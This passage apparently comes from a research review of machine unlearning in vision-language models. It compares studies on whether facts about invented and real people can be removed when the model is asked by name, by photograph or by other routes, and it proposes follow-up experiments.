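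| After photographs | Retain set, image questions, Correctness | 69 | 65 | 49 | 59 |
| After photographs | Retain set, name questions, Correctness | 36 | 18 | 34 | 34 |

The most useful comparison, though accidental, is between image questions and name questions about people the model was supposed to remember. Without the anchor, the localised version lost 20 points on the image questions but only 2 on the name questions, so the name questions hardly depended on whatever the edit damaged. Edits can also harm performance on name questions, since training the whole decoder halved that score. These results are consistent with the model storing two copies of a person, but also with it storing one copy that the edit made harder to reach from the photograph.

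Ko and colleagues don't report how well the model answered image questions about the people it was meant to forget after it had unlearned them by name, or name questions after it had unlearned them by photograph. A large drop in the image score after unlearning by name would be good evidence that the two kinds of question rely on something shared. If the score didn't drop, the model might store two copies of the facts or reach one copy by separate routes.

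LLaVA also showed little knowledge of the facts when asked by name. Before any unlearning, it correctly filled in only 16 per cent of the blanks in name questions about the forget set, compared with 76 per cent for image questions in the main experiments. The figures would fit a set of 50 questions, in which case unlearning by name reduced correct answers from eight to four. The band at layers 0 to 5 may therefore come from facts that the model had barely learned, because a trace scored by log-probability can show a clear peak even for such facts.

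### Other routes to the same person

Deleting Forsberg's data should do more than block two kinds of question. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* using IDUnlearn-Bench, a benchmark of 60 invented people. Each person has several face pictures, several fingerprints, documents such as travel and medical records, and relationships to other people. The researchers fine-tuned six models on about 167 direct questions per person, then tested seven unlearning methods with 4,860 probes that the models had not seen in training.

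Most methods changed little when asked to remove five people. MMUnlearner, which masks all but selected parameters, did more. With its mask on the language model, Qwen3-VL-4B gave these results for the five people:

| What the probe asks for | Number of probes | Base model | Profile-tuned model | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An attribute, given a name, face or fingerprint | 210 | 10.5% | 98.6% | 44.8% |
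| The person's identity, given an attribute, image or record | 110 | 20.9% | 70.0% | 49.1% |
| Whether two items belong to the same person | 40 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| A related person or the relationship, given several clues | 45 | 24.4% | 71.1% | 75.6% |

The model lost more than half of the attributes but could still answer questions that involved reconstructing an identity from relationships. The rise from 71.1 to 75.6 per cent is a difference of only two answers, so "unchanged" is a fair description. The perfect score on matching items is weak evidence because the correct answer to those probes is always "yes".

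Relationships may have survived because other people's profiles mention them, not because the model held extra copies of the forgotten profile. If Forsberg's friend is in the retain set, which MMUnlearner trains on, the friend's profile may still mention her. Sun and colleagues found something similar for attributes that many people share. Averaged over 15 MMUnlearner runs, at least one route still recovered gender in every case and medication in 98.7 per cent, but identity numbers in only 30.7 per cent. The medication entry is "None" for 41 of the 60 people.

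The comparison of names, faces and fingerprints is better evidence about separate routes. After the same kind of unlearning, Qwen3-VL-2B could still recover 24.6 per cent of the facts it had known from the name, 55.1 per cent from the face and 40.6 per cent from the fingerprint. At least one of the three recovered 71.0 per cent. If the routes always failed together as far as they could, that last figure would be 55.1 per cent, the same as for the face alone. If they failed independently, it would be

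$$1-(1-0.246)(1-0.551)(1-0.406) \approx 0.80$$

The result lies between the two, somewhat closer to independence. An edit can evidently block one route to a fact without blocking the others, though separate routes could still lead to the same stored copy.

The number of facts still available after masking also depends on the direction of the question. In the 4B model, the language mask left 40 per cent of the tested facts available when the question went from person to attribute, but all of them when it went from attribute to person. A model that no longer outputs Forsberg's address when asked where she lives might still output her name when asked who lives there. The pattern was reversed in LLaVA-1.5-7B, so testing either direction alone could miss facts that are still available in the other.

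### Is there a single pathway?

Sun and colleagues conclude that no single pathway controls access to stored facts about a person. They compared masks on the language model, the vision encoder and both, and the best choice varied with the task and model size. In Qwen3-VL-2B, the vision mask removed the most attributes, while the language mask protected best against reconstruction. In the 8B model, these results were reversed.

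These rankings are weak evidence about storage. The researchers fine-tuned only the language model and froze the vision encoder, so the encoder can't have stored anything new about the invented people. A vision mask that works must be interfering with recognition.

The results for the vision mask are also odd. A third of the attribute probes contain only text, so a change to the vision encoder alone shouldn't affect them. The profile-tuned 8B model answered nearly all the attribute probes before the update, so it should still have answered at least 31 per cent afterwards, but it answered only 19.5 per cent. Either the update also changed the language model, or the text questions came with some kind of image.

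The amount of unlearning may matter more than the pathway. When Qwen3-VL-4B had to forget one person instead of five, the language mask cut recall of that person's attributes to 23.8 per cent and reconstruction from 88.9 to 11.1 per cent. Recall of other people's attributes also fell, to 68.6 per cent, whereas it had stayed at 93.7 per cent with five people. So the same mask could block the relationship route, but with much more damage to what the model recalled about other people. The one-person reconstruction figure comes from only nine probes, but it is a reason not to treat the 75.6 per cent as a fixed property of where the model stores people.

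Results also differ between models. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the language mask reduced reconstruction for five people from 75.6 to 13.3 per cent. The base LLaVA, which had not been trained on these people, scored 62.2 per cent. Most of the 75.6 per cent must therefore come from guessing, and the fall to 13.3 per cent can't be only a loss of knowledge.

### Questions that cluster by person

By contrast, *AIM* seems to support a single representation of each person. *AIM* fine-tuned models on MLLMU-Bench and recorded the hidden state at the last token, just before the answer. It then grouped these states automatically and compared the groups with the people in the photographs. Normalised mutual information, which is 1 if the groups match the people exactly and 0 if the two are unrelated, was 0.94 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 0.99 for Qwen3-VL-8B in the last layer. The states for questions about Forsberg's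 job and birthplace were close together, while those for questions about visible features, such as shirt colour, didn't group by person.

A second experiment shows that this grouping has some bearing on how the models behave. The researchers learned a pattern of pixels which, when added to a photograph, made the model decline to answer four questions about the person. LLaVA then declined every other question they tried about stored facts, and Qwen3-VL declined 85 per cent of them. Both models still answered most questions about what was visible. Different facts about a person therefore seem to depend on a common signal from the photograph, which the added pattern blocks.

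But the clusters contain only image questions. *AIM* didn't test whether "Where does Lena Forsberg live?" lands near the same question asked with her photograph. In LLaVA, the score was only 0.29 at layer 12 and 0.48 at layer 24, so the clusters form in much later layers than those where Ko and colleagues place the facts. They probably show what the model has gathered by the time it answers, not how it stores that information.

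The clusters largely disappeared for photographs of people the model had not been trained on, as expected, but also for reworded questions about familiar people. A model with one general representation of Forsberg should group a reworded question about her with the original, so these clusters look more like a product of the particular pictures and questions in the training data.

The findings of *AIM* and IDUnlearn-Bench are compatible if the facts about a person share a signal within one type of cue, such as a face or a name, but different types of cue take partly separate routes through the model. *AIM*'s edits to the vision encoder can stop a model from answering when it is shown Forsberg's face, but they don't remove anything it can say when given her name.

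### Profiles that models barely learn

All these results concern invented people, each of whom a model learns about from a curated profile during fine-tuning. A model learns about real public figures during pretraining, from many pages that repeat the same facts in different words. Ko and colleagues acknowledge that the patterns they found may be sharper than those for people whose details are reinforced across the web.

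Invented people can also have the opposite problem. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember*, argue that models often fail to learn the profiles they are later supposed to forget. They gave fine-tuned LLaVA models a photograph and the words "The name of the person in the image is", then measured the probability of the right name. After training on MLLMU-Bench, the typical probability per token was about 10 per cent. Similarly, in *AIM*, LLaVA answered only 39 per cent of four-option questions correctly on the same benchmark, when guessing would give 25 per cent.

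Kwon and colleagues identify two causes. In a small experiment with one invented person, recall improved as they increased the number of training questions from 20, until signs of overfitting appeared at 180. Recall was also best when 70 per cent of the questions included the person's name. Their benchmark, ReMem, therefore has 100 images and 100 questions for each of 20 people. LLaVA-1.5-7B learned these profiles much better, giving the right keywords in 91.5 per cent of answers to the training questions and 81.3 per cent of answers when the images and wordings were new. On the name test, the typical probability per token rose to about 34 per cent.

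Kwon and colleagues also traced the models. The map for MLLMU-Bench was scattered, while the maps for ReMem and for a public figure showed clear effects, which for ReMem were in early layers. The KAIST study did find clear bands with MLLMU-Bench, but the difference may come from the method. Kwon and colleagues used Basu and colleagues' method, which can't detect how the model processes the face. They also measured recovered probability. If the right name has a probability of 1 per cent in the clean run, restoring a layer can hardly recover more than one percentage point, wherever the name is stored. A flat map may therefore show only that the model doesn't know the answer well.

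Their finding is a reason to be careful about the KAIST bands, particularly for names, but it doesn't refute them. The KAIST version of LLaVA had learned the image questions fairly well. The same objection applies less to IDUnlearn-Bench, since its fine-tuned models answered almost every direct question about a person's attributes. Ko and colleagues tested PAVA on ReMem but published traces only for MLLMU-Bench. Running their photograph and name traces on a LLaVA trained with ReMem would show whether the two bands remain when the model knows the facts well from both photographs and names.

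### Recognising a person and recalling a fact

A wrong answer about a real person can mean that the model either failed to recognise the face or lacked the fact. Two studies from 2026 tried to separate these failures, but their results differ on which is more common.

In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) gave four models questions from PopVQA, Cohen and colleagues' set of pictures of well-known subjects. To test recognition, they asked four times whether the picture showed a named subject, once with the right name and three times with wrong ones. A model passed if it got all four answers right, a one in 16 chance with random guessing. If it passed but answered the factual question wrongly, they asked that question again, this time naming the subject.

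Depending on the model, it failed to recognise the subject in 9.2 to 22.7 per cent of questions. In another 36.8 to 37.7 per cent, it recognised the subject but didn't know the fact, even when told the subject's name. In 14.4 to 21.0 per cent, it could give the fact only when the question named the subject.

*Find the Clue, Not the Scene* attributed about three-quarters of errors to recognition. It used a different set of questions and newer models that write out their reasoning before answering. Naming the subject in the question fixed 84.9 per cent of the recognition failures.

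Part of the disagreement must come from what each study counts as recognition. A model might confirm that a picture shows Robin Williams, reject three randomly chosen celebrities, and still mistake him for another comedian when asked about his wife. Vo and colleagues would count this as recognition. *Find the Clue*, which used another model to read the written reasoning, would count it as a recognition failure. Vo and colleagues also removed every question that any of their models could answer from a blank image, which probably left them with harder facts. They acknowledge that a model can pass their recognition test without identifying the subject precisely enough to answer the question.

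The studies agree that models can often retrieve a fact about a well-known subject from a name but not from a picture. This is hard to explain if the model has a good second copy of the fact tied to the face. For public figures, the most likely explanation seems to be a single store that the model reaches more reliably from the name than from the photograph, which fits the two-hop account. The KAIST study found the reverse for its invented people, perhaps because fine-tuning tied their facts to the pictures. If so, they are a poor guide to how a pretrained model connects a celebrity's face with facts it learned from text, although they may be a good guide to someone whose photograph and details appear together in a fine-tuning set.

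### What a study of public figures would need

Researchers would first have to establish which faces the model can identify and which facts it can give. For each person, they should show it several photographs and ask for the name without suggesting it, then use the name to ask for each fact in several wordings. A blank image would reveal which answers the model can guess. To compare the two bands, researchers should use facts that the model gives for both the name and the photograph. Facts that it gives only for the name are also useful, because a trace could show how far the person's identity gets before recall from the photograph fails.

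The choice of pictures matters more with photographs of real people than with invented portraits. When a model was about to name the wrong subject, *Find the Clue* inserted a distinctive visual detail into its reasoning, such as the keys that traditionally identify Saint Peter. This raised the share of correct names by 13.3 points, while a general description of the picture raised it by 2.1. A footballer's shirt could similarly help a model name the player. To isolate the face, researchers would have to crop or match the pictures, and they would again need "Who is this?" as a control.

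The weight transplant is the hardest part to repeat, because there is usually no version of the model that lacks the facts. Researchers could choose a model whose pretraining data and intermediate checkpoints are public, find people whose pages first appear between two checkpoints, and copy layers from the later checkpoint into the earlier one. That would also transfer general improvements, so they should compare the gain for these people with the gain for people who were already well covered before the earlier checkpoint. Public data would also let them count how often each fact occurs and check whether frequently repeated facts are spread over more layers.

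After any edit, researchers would need to test the model with more than the original question. IDUnlearn-Bench has a reasonable list of what to try: the person's name, other photographs, the reverse question, and relationships with people whose facts remain in the model.

A less demanding experiment could first narrow the gap between invented and real people. Researchers could teach LLaVA three groups of invented people, giving each person one, ten or a hundred pages and the same number of photographs, with the wording and poses varied. They would train until the model answered equally well about all three groups, then compare the traces and the number of layers they had to edit to remove a fact. If the bands widened and the edits became less effective as the number of pages grew, results from single curated profiles would underestimate how hard it is to delete a public figure. If nothing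 changed up to a hundred pages, Ko and colleagues' caveat about redundant data would matter less, though facts learned in pretraining could still behave differently.
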